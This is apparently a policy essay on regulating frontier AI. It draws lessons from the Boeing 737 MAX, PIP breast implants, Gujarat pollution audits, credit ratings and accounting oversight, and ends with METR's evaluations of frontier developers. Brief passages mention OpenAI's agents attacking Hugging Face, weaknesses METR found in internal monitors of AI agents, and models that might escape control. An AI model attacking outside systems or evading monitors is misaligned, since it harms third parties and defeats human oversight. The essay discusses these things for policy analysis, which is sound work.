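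Sponsors also present spending tests as protection for startups. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, a statement from Rep. Obernolte's office, quotes Rep. Scott Franklin as saying that the bill lets smaller innovators avoid "unnecessary federal red tape". OpenAI also said it wanted to protect startups, but its blueprint left the threshold undefined. In her commentary on the blueprint, Khan is more cautious about such promises. She points out that audits and tests can become a cost of entry for a startup about to reach the frontier tier, so the protection depends on where the threshold is and who pays.

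### Intended use and the example of drugs

Drug law relies on intended use. In the United States, a product is a drug if its seller intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, or if it is not a food and is intended to affect the structure or function of the body. A company can sell peppermint tea as a drink without FDA approval, but if the label says the tea cures ulcers, it is an unapproved drug.

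This test matches regulation to a product's purpose well, but it gives sellers some control over whether their products are covered. In 2010 a federal appeals court ruled that the FDA could not regulate electronic cigarettes as drugs unless companies sold them for a therapeutic purpose, such as helping people quit smoking. Sellers who made no such claim could avoid the drug rules, although the nicotine had the same effect on the body.

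The FDA does not have to accept a label that is plainly false. In late 2024 it warned several websites selling the ingredients of popular weight-loss drugs "for research use only". The sites also described what the products did for people who took them, and the FDA treated that as evidence that the products were meant for human use.

The EU AI Act similarly relies on intended purpose to decide which systems are high-risk, such as software for screening job applicants. This test works reasonably well for hiring software, because a company that sells it can hardly deny what it is for. But a general-purpose model has no single purpose, so its developer could forbid biological research in the terms of service and then say that it never intended the model for such work. If regulators ignored the terms and looked at what customers could do with the model, they would be testing capability rather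 than intent.

Drug law also shows the limits of approval for a stated purpose. Doctors may prescribe an approved drug for other conditions, and by one estimate from 2001, about a fifth of US prescriptions were for uses the FDA had not approved. Doctors and pharmacists supervise those uses, but a license to release a model "for customer service" would have no comparable safeguard once the model was public.

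### Who can revise the definition

Lawmakers can let an official decide case by case which systems are covered instead of setting a test. The June executive order does this by having the NSA director decide which models are "covered frontier models." An official can designate a model like C, which no numerical test would cover. But developers cannot predict which models will be designated, and the official can favor one company over another.

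The EU procedure reduces that danger. The Commission works from published criteria, and the scientific panel can raise an alarm before officials notice a problem. A developer can ask for a new assessment six months after designation and can also go to court. However, a distilled model may spread widely while officials prepare a decision.

A power to designate can also fall out of use. After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress let a council of US regulators designate financial companies other than banks for stricter supervision. The council designated four, and GE Capital sold enough of its business to lose the designation. MetLife sued, and in 2016 a federal judge threw out its designation, partly because the council had not considered the costs. By the end of 2018 regulators had released the other two, leaving no company on the list, although the council still had the power to designate.

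Changing a general threshold raises the same conflict between speed and control. Under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, the energy secretary could propose a new definition to replace the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, the change would take effect only if Congress approved it by joint resolution. A joint resolution must pass both chambers and normally needs the president's signature, like any other law. The secretary's proposal might put the subject on Congress's agenda, but it wouldn't make the change much faster.

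The states also leave the decision to their legislatures. California's Department of Technology must advise lawmakers on the definitions every year, which at least gives them a regular reason to look at the numbers. The first Illinois report is not due until January 2029. If the compute needed for a given ability halves every eight months, that compute will have fallen roughly 13-fold between mid-2026, when the state legislature passed the law, and the report's due date.

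The FRONTIER Act would let the under secretary raise, but not lower, the compute, revenue and spending thresholds by regulation, after public notice and comment. An increase would take effect no sooner than 180 days after publication. At least every two years, the under secretary would have to decide whether an increase was warranted and publish the reasons.

That design protects small companies from a regulator that wants to expand its reach, but it fits badly with the bill's instruction that the under secretary set thresholds covering the developers who present catastrophic risk, taking into account better algorithms and hardware. Better algorithms let smaller training runs produce dangerous models, so they are mainly a reason to lower the compute threshold, which the under secretary is not allowed to do.

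The restriction also limits emergency powers. The commerce secretary could suspend a "frontier model" that presented an imminent catastrophic risk, but Model C, at 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, would not meet the definition. Officials would have to find another law to use against it, much as they did with export controls in June. Congress could allow the secretary to cover a smaller model temporarily, with published evidence and a right of appeal, without letting officials lower the general threshold.

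Khan points out that the "adaptive" institutions OpenAI calls for would have discretion over their own rules, and that the companies with the most technical knowledge would be well placed to influence how they use it. She argues that binding requirements should change only through notice and comment, with reasons given for each change. This slows revision, but it lets outsiders see who asked for a change and gives companies time to plan.

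### The bank threshold and Silicon Valley Bank

Lawmakers have moved a regulatory threshold before, in banking. In 2010, after the financial crisis, Congress required stricter supervision of bank holding companies with at least $50 billion in assets. Medium-sized banks complained that the rules treated them like Wall Street giants. Greg Becker, the chief executive of Silicon Valley Bank, asked senators in 2015 for a higher threshold and said that banks like his posed no systemic risk. In 2018 Congress raised the threshold to $250 billion.

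The law let the Federal Reserve keep applying stricter rules to banks above $100 billion where it saw a need. In 2019 the Fed chose lighter rules for most banks between $100 billion and $250 billion. SVB then grew from about $71 billion in assets at the end of 2019 to about $211 billion two years later. It put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. On March 9, 2023, depositors withdrew $42 billion, and regulators closed the bank the next day. The government then guaranteed all of its deposits to protect the wider financial system, although SVB had never reached the size at which the law presumed a bank to be a danger to that system.

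A Federal Reserve review that April concluded that the lighter rules and less assertive supervision had contributed to the failure. Under the pre-2019 rules, SVB would have had to hold more assets it could sell quickly. The review estimated that SVB would have been about 9% short of that requirement in December 2022 and 17% short in February 2023, which would have forced the bank to act or alerted supervisors.

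The threshold was not the only cause of SVB's failure. The bank managed an ordinary risk badly, and supervisors already knew about many of its weaknesses. It had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks had. The Fed's stress tests at the time also put little emphasis on rising interest rates, so an earlier test might not have exposed the problem. Stricter rules would probably have made the failure less likely, but they might not have prevented it.

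AI developers can grow faster than SVB did, so a test based on data from the past calendar year or the past three years may cover them late. The Fed's experience also suggests that discretion to cover smaller firms is not enough if officials can choose not to use it. A law could require officials to review any developer whose spending or compute had doubled within a year, and to publish their reasons if they leave it out. The FRONTIER Act's biennial review is limited to whether the thresholds should go up. The bill would let one official raise them, which took an act of Congress for banks in 2018, and it is unclear whether a successor could lower them again.

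## When regulators delegate certification: aircraft, medical devices and the EU AI Act

Once a law defines which systems it covers, someone has to examine them, and few regulators employ enough experts to do it all themselves. American aviation officials let manufacturers' staff certify much of an aircraft. European governments let private companies certify medical devices, and part of the EU's AI Act uses the same arrangement. The aviation and medical device arrangements have both run for decades, and each has had a notorious failure.

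### How Boeing certifies for the FAA

Federal law allows the FAA to delegate certification to private parties. For decades it appointed individual engineers at each manufacturer, who checked designs on its behalf and dealt directly with its staff. In 2005 it issued rules for the current program, Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), which authorizes a whole unit within a company. The FAA (2026) describes Boeing's unit, whose members are Boeing employees, as an independent group that represents the FAA within the company.

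Suppose Boeing redesigns a fuel pump. Once Boeing and the FAA agree on a certification plan, the FAA decides which findings to make itself. For the rest, Boeing's designers run the tests, and a member of Boeing's certification unit reviews the results and signs a finding that the pump complies. The FAA accepts that signature and checks a sample of the unit's work. Broderick reports in *Boeing’s Delegation Renewals Come With Homework From FAA* that Boeing's authority covers five functions, including type certificates. The unit can also issue the airworthiness certificate that each finished aircraft needs.

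While Boeing was developing the 737 MAX, the unit had about 1,500 members, and an FAA office of about 45 people oversaw them.

### The flight-control software of the 737 MAX

Boeing launched the 737 MAX in 2011 to compete with a more fuel-efficient Airbus. The plane was the twelfth derivative of the 737, so the FAA approved it in March 2017 by amending an existing type certificate, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft* (2020). Officials therefore focused on what had changed since earlier versions.

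The MAX had larger engines that sat farther forward, which tended to push the nose up in some maneuvers. Boeing added software called MCAS, which could push the nose down by moving the horizontal tail without a command from the pilots. At first MCAS could move the tail by only 0.6 degrees at a time and needed signals from two kinds of sensor. In March 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds, raised the limit to 2.5 degrees and made it depend on a single sensor, which measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If that sensor failed, MCAS could push the nose down repeatedly.

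Boeing's unit had several chances to warn the FAA about MCAS. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and he called the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would react in about four seconds. At least four members of the unit knew about the test, and congressional investigators found that none of them told the FAA. In 2013 Boeing employees discussed presenting MCAS as part of an older system, because a new function might require more certification work and pilot training, and a member of the unit agreed with this approach.

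In 2020 the Transportation Department's inspector general reported that FAA flight-test staff knew MCAS had become more powerful, but that key certification engineers did not, because Boeing had not sent them updated documents. By November 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the project's 87 certification plans to Boeing. A panel of aviation regulators from ten jurisdictions found signs of undue pressure on members of the Boeing unit doing this work, and 39% of members who responded to a 2016 Boeing survey said they had perceived such pressure.

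In October 2018 a faulty sensor reading triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight, and the plane crashed when the crew could not recover. The FAA then estimated that the worldwide MAX fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the software. It sent pilots emergency instructions but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. In March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed in much the same way, bringing the death toll to 346. FAA officials themselves had decided to let the MAX keep flying after the first crash, so delegation cannot explain that decision.

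The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) blamed both Boeing and the FAA. The committee's Democratic majority wrote the report (Fox Business, *US House report blasts failures of Boeing, FAA in 737 MAX certification*). It identified five main factors: production pressure, faulty assumptions, a culture of concealment, "conflicted representation", and Boeing's influence over the FAA (JURIST, *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe*, 2020). "Conflicted representation" refers to a unit whose members represented the FAA while working for Boeing.

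The fifth factor suggests that ending delegation would not be enough. FAA managers had overruled their own technical experts "at the behest of Boeing", according to Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX crashes* (2020). For example, FAA specialists wanted better protection for the MAX's rudder cables in case an engine broke apart, but managers sided with Boeing.

### The 2020 reform and Boeing's authority today

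The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which Congress passed in December 2020, requires the FAA to approve each new member of a manufacturer's certification unit. The FAA may not delegate findings on critical design features until it has checked the company's assumptions about how pilots will react. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information, including details of systems that act without a pilot's command. Managers who interfere with the unit's members face fines.

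These rules address what went wrong with MCAS quite precisely, but the law cannot easily remove pressure inside a company. In February 2024 an expert panel created by the act reported that Boeing's reorganization of its unit had reduced the opportunities for retaliation but not eliminated them.

The FAA also took back from Boeing the more routine job of issuing airworthiness certificates, for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022, after production problems. Government inspectors then issued the certificate for every new MAX, but in January 2024 a panel called a door plug still blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight. Boeing had delivered the aircraft about two months earlier without four bolts that should have held the panel in place. The FAA limited MAX production to 38 aircraft a month in response, as Aero Corner's *FAA Will Let Boeing Resume Certifying Its Own 737 MAX and 787* recounts.

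In September 2025 Boeing and the FAA began certifying new aircraft in alternate weeks. After eight months, the FAA reported that its findings on production quality were comparable whoever issued the certificates. Since July 20, 2026, Boeing has again been able to certify all new 737 MAX and 787 aircraft, and its wider delegated authority runs until 2028. Alternating weeks was a sensible experiment, although Boeing knew that the FAA was watching. It tested whether Boeing can judge that a finished aircraft matches its approved design, but it provides little evidence about whether Boeing's certification unit would report a dangerous design.

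### The case for delegation

The main argument for delegation is that regulators would need far more staff and money to do all the work themselves. In March 2019 the FAA's acting head told senators that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion to do so. Delegation can also free experts for harder work. In 2025 the FAA said that letting Boeing issue some certificates again would allow more inspectors to watch critical stages of assembly. A government committee of aviation experts concluded in January 2020 that the delegation system was sound and that certifying the 737 MAX as an entirely new aircraft would not necessarily have made it safer.

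The safety record also counts in favor of delegation. MIT statistician Arnold Barnett estimated that an airline passenger's risk of dying fell from one in 350,000 per boarding between 1968 and 1977 to one in 13.7 million between 2018 and 2022, a period that includes both MAX crashes. From February 2009 until January 2025, no accident on a large US passenger airline killed more than one passenger. Manufacturers' employees checked many of the aircraft designs throughout these years.

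Aviation shows that a very safe industry can rely heavily on delegated certification, but better pilot training, air traffic control and accident investigation deserve much of the credit for its safety record, so we can't conclude from that record that delegation makes flying safer.

### Medical devices and the PIP scandal

A company that wants to sell a new pacemaker in Europe applies to a private certifier called a notified body, rather than to a government agency. A national authority assesses companies that want to certify devices, designates the competent ones and notifies the European Commission, hence the name. The manufacturer chooses a notified body from any EU country and pays it. The notified body examines the device's technical documents and the manufacturer's quality management system, meaning its procedures for designing, making and monitoring its products. With the resulting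 certificate, the manufacturer can put the CE mark on the device and sell it throughout the EU. Makers of the simplest devices, such as ordinary bandages, declare compliance themselves.

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) deceived its notified body, TÜV Rheinland, for about a decade. It showed TÜV Rheinland documents for medical-grade silicone but filled most of its breast implants with cheaper industrial silicone. TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, always with notice, and never inspected its business records or the implants. Purchase records might have shown that PIP was buying too little of the approved silicone. French health officials discovered the fraud in March 2010 after reports of unusually frequent ruptures. By then, as many as 400,000 women worldwide had received PIP implants.

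In 2017, in a case a German patient had brought against TÜV Rheinland, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a notified body had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records. But if it had evidence that a device might not comply, it had to take all the necessary steps to find out. The court left compensation to national law. The German patient lost her case, while a Paris appeal court found in 2021 that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent.

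The ruling exposed a weakness in the old rules. Certifiers that looked only at what the manufacturer chose to show them were unlikely to find the evidence that would have required them to investigate further.

### The shortage after the 2017 reform

The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 closed that gap. Notified bodies must now inspect each manufacturer without notice at least once every five years and test samples. Manufacturers must also provide more clinical evidence. Every notified body had to apply for designation again, and experts from the Commission and other member states joined the national authority in assessing it.

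Many certifiers left the market or took years to qualify. Tougher checks after the PIP scandal had already cut the number of notified bodies for devices from more than 80 in 2012 to fewer than 60 by 2017. Only eight had qualified under the new regulation by mid-December 2019, though it was due to apply the following May (Brennan, *Number 8*, 2019). The sister regulation for diagnostic tests got its first notified body only in October 2019, when experts were already warning of a shortfall (Brennan, *EC Unveils First Notified Body Designation Under IVDR*).

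The EU postponed the device rules by a year, mainly because of the pandemic, but the backlog kept growing. By October 2022 manufacturers had filed 8,120 applications, and notified bodies had issued 1,990 certificates. A review typically took 13 to 18 months. About 17,000 certificates issued under the old rules were due to expire in the first five months of 2024. Some manufacturers dropped specialized products, including catheters for newborns with heart defects, instead of paying to recertify them.

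In 2023 the EU let many devices with old certificates stay on sale until the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on their risk. The reform was meant to replace weak certification but prolonged it for up to a decade. The number of notified bodies had recovered to about 50 by 2025, but the delays had created pressure to loosen the rules. On December 3, 2026, the European Parliament's health committee voted on a further reform. TÜV-Verband, the German association of testing companies, warned that fewer independent checks and exemptions from the AI Act could create new risks for patients. Its members sell such checks, but they also carry out the ones that would be dropped.

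### How the AI Act reuses the chain

The AI Act applies this system to "high-risk" AI. Some systems are high-risk because they have a use the Act lists as sensitive, such as hiring or education. Others are high-risk because they are safety components of products that already need outside certification, such as many medical devices. Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026), who work for Germany's accreditation body but express their own views, map which assessment procedures apply to each type of high-risk system in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, sets the dates when the duties begin.

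| High-risk system | Example | Who assesses it before sale? | Duties begin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most listed uses | Software that ranks job applicants | The developer | December 2, 2027 |
| Listed uses of biometrics | A system that infers emotions from faces | The developer, if it fully applies official standards; otherwise a notified body | December 2, 2027 |
| Safety components of certain products | Software that controls an insulin pump | Usually the product's notified body | August 2, 2028 |

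Under the EU AI Act, a company that sells hiring software checks its own documents and declares that the software complies. Market authorities can investigate later, but no outsider has to examine the software before it affects job applicants.

Whether the AI Act treats AI in a product as high-risk depends on product laws that mostly predate modern AI. If the product law does not require outside certification, the AI generally does not count as high-risk. Jacobs and colleagues found that most custom-made medical devices fall outside the high-risk category for this reason. Custom-made software that guides treatment could therefore be exempt from the high-risk rules even if a mistake might kill the patient.

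Jacobs and colleagues also argue that certifiers must examine both the system and the organization behind it, because an AI system can change after it is tested. Under the original act, a certifier could in some cases test a system without auditing its developer's quality management. The Commission's 2025 draft amendment would have let certifiers in other cases audit quality management without testing the system. Lawmakers fixed this problem before the rules took effect, and the final text requires both checks for products that go to a notified body.

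### Late standards and few certifiers

The amendment postponed the rules for listed uses by 16 months and those for products by a year. It took effect on July 27, 2026, according to the law firm Cooley, six days before the rules for listed uses would have applied. Lawmakers blamed the delay on late technical standards and on member states that had not set up their authorities and assessment systems in time. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* reported that some member states had not formally named those authorities a week before the August 2025 deadline.

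The first certifiers are only now appearing. DEKRA, a German testing company, says the Dutch accreditation council gave it the first accreditation for biometric systems under the act. In March 2026 BSI (2026), a British rival, announced a temporary accreditation from the same council. Before an accredited company becomes a notified body, a national authority must designate it and notify the Commission. There appears to be no clear public count of how many companies have completed this process for AI. In July, TÜV-Verband's *KI-MIG* was still urging Germany to set up its notification process quickly.

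The EU has tried to avoid a certification bottleneck like the one for medical devices. Notified bodies for certain other products may assess AI in those products if an authority has already checked their independence and competence against the AI Act's requirements. They must apply for full designation by January 28, 2028. The amendment's preamble describes this temporary power as lasting 18 months, so it would expire about six months before the product rules apply. If regulators read it that way, manufacturers could face a shortage of notified bodies when they need certificates.

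The amendment also changes who hires the certifier in a few cases, mostly for biometric systems. When a company builds a high-risk system on its own general-purpose model and needs an outside assessment, it applies to the Commission, which assigns the work to a notified body and can take it away immediately if it is done poorly. Unlike PIP, these developers cannot choose their own certifier, though they still pay for the assessment.

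### General-purpose models and the AI Office

Notified bodies play no part in approving general-purpose models. Developers of models with "systemic risk", a category that depends partly on training compute, must test their own models and reduce serious risks, but they do not need a certificate before release. Only the Commission supervises these developers, through its AI Office, and it gained the power to fine them in August 2026. In *EU AI Act enforcement reshapes Europe’s technology strategy*, McConvey (2026) counts this oversight of the most powerful systems among the act's main new powers.

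The AI Office can evaluate a model itself if the developer's documents are not enough to determine whether the model complies, or if the office needs to investigate a systemic risk. It can demand access to the model, including its source code, and appoint independent experts to evaluate it. If the office suspected that a model could help someone attack power grids, it could hire security researchers, give them access that the developer would not have offered, and use their findings to decide whether to restrict the model. The researchers would work for the regulator, so the developer could not replace them with a more lenient team.

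The weakness of this design is that a dangerous model may be in use for months before anyone outside the company evaluates it. The AI Office also needs enough experts of its own to know when to investigate and whether the outside team did a good job. The July amendment calls for enough permanent staff with deep technical expertise, but makes this subject to the EU's budget process.

### What AI would need for delegation to work

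Delegation has worked best when the certifier was applying a familiar standard. Engineers know how to test a fuel pump, and the FAA can check their calculations. MCAS, the flight-control software on the 737 MAX, was a new function with uncertain effects on pilots, and the FAA left too much of its assessment to Boeing. Frontier AI has few tests as well established as those for a fuel pump. Outside evaluators could run the ones that exist or check a developer's security procedures, but a regulator that delegated its judgment on a new danger, such as a model's ability to escape control, would repeat the FAA's mistake.

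A certifier also needs access to information the company would prefer to hide. The AI Office has the power to get this information about general-purpose models, and the draft Great American AI Act would give licensed evaluators access to unredacted records. The White House accord creates no legal right of access. Even full access does little good if evaluators fear the consequences of using it, as some Boeing employees did. Outside evaluators don't report to anyone at the company, but most still depend on it for their fees.

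Regulators must also be able to spot a bad certifier. This is easier in aviation, where crashes are public and investigators usually find the cause, than it was with PIP's breast implants, which ruptured slowly inside patients who did not know what was in them. Some AI failures are equally hard to see. For example, a model that helps a criminal design a virus may leave no trace of its role, so regulators would have to spot-check evaluators' work instead of waiting for accidents. Delegation is therefore unsafe if the agency cannot afford experts to do those checks.

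Finally, a mandate needs enough competent certifiers when it takes effect, and Europe has now failed to meet that condition for both medical devices and AI. To avoid an open-ended delay, a law could keep a fixed date and, if private certifiers are not ready by then, have a public agency assess systems, starting with the most dangerous.

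## Whether evaluators can be independent of the companies that pay them

PIP chose TÜV Rheinland and paid its fees, so it could have looked for another certifier if TÜV Rheinland had asked to see the purchase records. A developer that hires an auditor under the Illinois law or the White House accord will have the same option. Without bribing anyone, it can ask three firms how they would carry out the audit and hire the one whose plan looks least troublesome. The other two will learn that clients prefer less troublesome audits.

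The pressure affects honest auditors too. In 2002 Max Bazerman, George Loewenstein and Don Moore argued that most bad audits come from unconscious bias rather than corruption. An auditor who has worked closely with a client for years tends to read unclear evidence in the client's favor without noticing.

Concern for reputation, by contrast, gives certifiers a reason to be strict, because buyers will stop trusting a certifier's certificates if its clients keep failing. But this only restrains a certifier when somebody reads the certificates and can choose whether to rely on them. If a company needs a certificate only to satisfy the law, one from a lenient certifier is as useful as one from a strict certifier, and often cheaper.

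### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on whether different incentives produce more honest audits comes from factories in the western Indian state of Gujarat. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment there with the state's pollution regulator, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

Since 1996 Gujarat had required factories with high pollution potential to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visited three times, measured pollutants in the factory's water and air emissions, and sent a report to the regulator. The rules looked strict. Audit teams had to be recertified every two years, an audit firm could work for the same factory for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify a firm that filed false reports.

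Auditors and factories said a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees, then about $200. Factories paid 24,000 rupees on average, while proper sampling at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements they reported.

The experiment covered all 473 eligible factories in two industrial regions. The researchers left 240 under the old system and randomly put 233 under a new one, which differed in four ways:

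- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to use it.
- A central fund paid the auditors a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges returned unannounced to repeat 20% of the measurements, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

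Under the old system, 29% of audit readings falsely showed that a factory met the pollution limit. Many of these readings were just below the limit, where they would look plausible. Under the new system, false reports of compliance fell by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems in the same year reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement was not simply due to choosing more honest auditors.

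The factories then cut their emissions by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, a modest amount compared with the differences between factories. The dirtiest factories made most of the cuts, probably because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for large violations.

The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed, though other evidence in their data suggests that paying for accuracy helped. They also argue that the changes depend on one another. If nobody checked, an auditor could take the higher pay without doing the work. If factories still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still be valuable to an auditor, even with some checks.

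Duflo and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to other industries, and frontier AI differs from the industries they studied in Gujarat in two important ways. The first is that evaluators would have far fewer clients. Suppose the law requires five developers to be audited twice a year, and four evaluators share the work. If officials repeated 20% of these ten audits, they would repeat only two a year, and the average evaluator would be checked once every two years. Because there are so few audits, officials could repeat all ten instead.

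The other difference is what evaluators measure. Two honest AI evaluators may disagree about whether a model would try to escape control, because they have no accepted test for it, whereas engineers who sample the same wastewater should get similar numbers. Paying AI evaluators for agreement could then reward whoever guesses what the other will write. Repeat checks would work better for tests with clear answers, such as whether a model can break into a particular network. They might even be easier than in Gujarat, since a second team can test a saved copy of the same model, while a factory's wastewater changes every day.

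### Credit-rating agencies

Credit rating agencies are a closer parallel in the number of clients. A credit rating is an opinion on how likely a borrower is to repay a bond. The agencies originally sold ratings to investors, who could stop buying them if they were inaccurate.

US regulators then gave the ratings official weight. In 1936 they barred banks from buying bonds that the rating manuals classed as speculative. In 1975 the SEC began to let brokers hold less capital against highly rated bonds if the rating came from a "nationally recognized statistical rating organization". It gave that status to Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch, without publishing criteria for newcomers. It later recognized a few more agencies, but mergers had brought the number back to three by the end of 2000. An investor with a low opinion of the agencies still needed their ratings to comply with the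 rules.

The credit rating agency Moody's began to charge the companies that issued bonds in 1970, and its competitor S&P did the same in 1974. The economists John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie used the difference in timing to study how these payments affected ratings. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher on average than S&P's ratings of the same bonds. After S&P began to charge issuers, its ratings rose and the gap disappeared.

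Having issuers pay for their own ratings did the most damage in mortgage securities. Thousands of companies issue ordinary bonds, but a few investment banks assembled most of the mortgage securities, so an agency that upset one of them could lose a large part of its income. The banks could also show a planned security to several agencies and pay only for the ratings they used. The official US inquiry into the 2008 financial crisis found that 83% of the mortgage securities Moody's rated triple-A in 2006 were later downgraded.

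The rating agencies' models also badly underestimated the chance that house prices would fall nationwide, so payment was not the only cause. But research that Duflo and colleagues cite suggests that incentives mattered too. One study compared ratings of the same companies by an agency that issuers paid and one that investors paid. The two agencies' ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

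Reforms changed how credit rating agencies are recognized and overseen, but issuers still choose and pay them. A 2006 law opened recognition to any agency that met published criteria, yet the same three firms still issue more than 90% of ratings. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 told federal agencies to remove ratings from their rules and required the SEC to inspect the rating agencies every year. The Senate had voted 64 to 35 to have a public board assign an agency to each new structured security, such as one backed by a bundle of mortgages. The final law required a study instead, and the SEC never adopted the Senate's plan.

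A law that accepted approvals only from licensed evaluators would give those evaluators a similar official status. The history of ratings suggests that the risk is greatest when a few clients provide most of the business, as they would in frontier AI.

### The audit oversight board

In 2000, the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting and other services. Enron collapsed in December 2001 after hiding debts that Andersen failed to expose. Until then, accounting firms had mostly reviewed one another's work.

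In 2002 Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a nonprofit corporation under SEC supervision. An accounting firm must register with the board to audit a company listed in the United States. The board inspects the largest firms every year and most others at least every three years, and it can fine firms or bar them from auditing public companies. Most of its money comes from a compulsory fee on listed companies, which have no say in who inspects their auditors. The 2002 law also banned auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit.

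Some foreign governments, including China's, refused for years to let the board inspect auditors in their countries, although those auditors' clients sold shares in the United States. Phillip Lamoreaux, an accounting scholar, compared these auditors with foreign auditors that the board could inspect. Auditors that faced inspection were more likely to warn that a client might go out of business and to report weaknesses in its financial controls. The companies still chose and paid their auditors, so inspection seems to improve audits even when the conflict of interest remains.

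It has not made audits reliably good. Inspectors found that the auditor had too little evidence for its opinion in 39% of the audits the board examined in 2024, and in 20% of those done by the four largest firms. Inspectors pick risky audits, so the rate for all audits is probably lower. A poorly supported opinion can also still be correct.

The board can inspect these four firms, but it can hardly threaten to close one. Andersen lost its clients after prosecutors charged it over the destruction of Enron documents, and Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC were the only large firms left. By 2008 they audited 98% of US public companies with more than $1 billion in revenue. When KPMG admitted in 2005 to selling illegal tax shelters, the Justice Department settled for $456 million instead of taking it to trial. Many observers thought the government feared ending up with only three large firms. An AI regulator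 with only four competent evaluators would find it just as hard to revoke a license.

### Who evaluates AI developers now

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, is the most prominent of the few outside organizations that have examined frontier developers closely. It relies on donations, mainly from foundations and individuals, and has a small contract with the European AI Office. It takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier companies. According to its *Updates*, METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026.

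METR accepts large numbers of free tokens from developers, which it uses to run their models. Tokens are less tempting than salaries, but an evaluator that lost them would have to pay market prices for the same use.

Other evaluators are more commercial. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names METR, the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and mentions early talks with Hugging Face. It says an evaluator needs qualities including expertise and independence, which partly means holding no equity in the company. Accenture has a different interest, because in December 2025 it formed a business group with Anthropic to help large companies adopt Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Accenture is far too big to depend on Anthropic, but it sells more of this help if customers trust Claude.

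Evaluators' access varies by assignment. One METR employee spent three weeks testing Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring AI agents and found several new weaknesses. Later in 2026, one employee from METR and one from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, did the same at OpenAI. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, METR's investigators worked at OpenAI for six days in total and took no payment for the assessment, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*.

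The companies also keep some control over what the public learns. For a report in May 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models and read the models' written reasoning. The companies could decide which non-public evidence METR published but could not edit its report, according to backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*.

In an older post, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR said it had not claimed to audit anything or to provide meaningful oversight. Companies and lawmakers now want outside evaluators to do both.

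### METR's assessment of Anthropic

One test of an unpaid evaluator began on August 12, 2026, when METR started an eleven-week study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Such a speedup could shorten the time outsiders have to respond to new dangers. The study took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff and included about fifteen interviews and a review of internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic gave METR free tokens but did not pay it.

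METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times. Benchmark scores alone gave an estimate of 1.9 times, but other reasonable ways of analyzing them gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, so METR also relied on other evidence.

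METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR could still share its main conclusions about risk, and could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the missing material. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

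That reason is plausible and partly about safety, since faster competitors could make the whole field more dangerous. But details that might help a competitor might also embarrass Anthropic, and Anthropic decides what to remove. A critic who suspects that the true figure is 1.3, or 3, cannot check.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR did not endorse Anthropic's reasoning and noted that readers had to rely on METR's judgment "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR (2025) had earlier found that Anthropic's redactions in another risk report were justified on balance.

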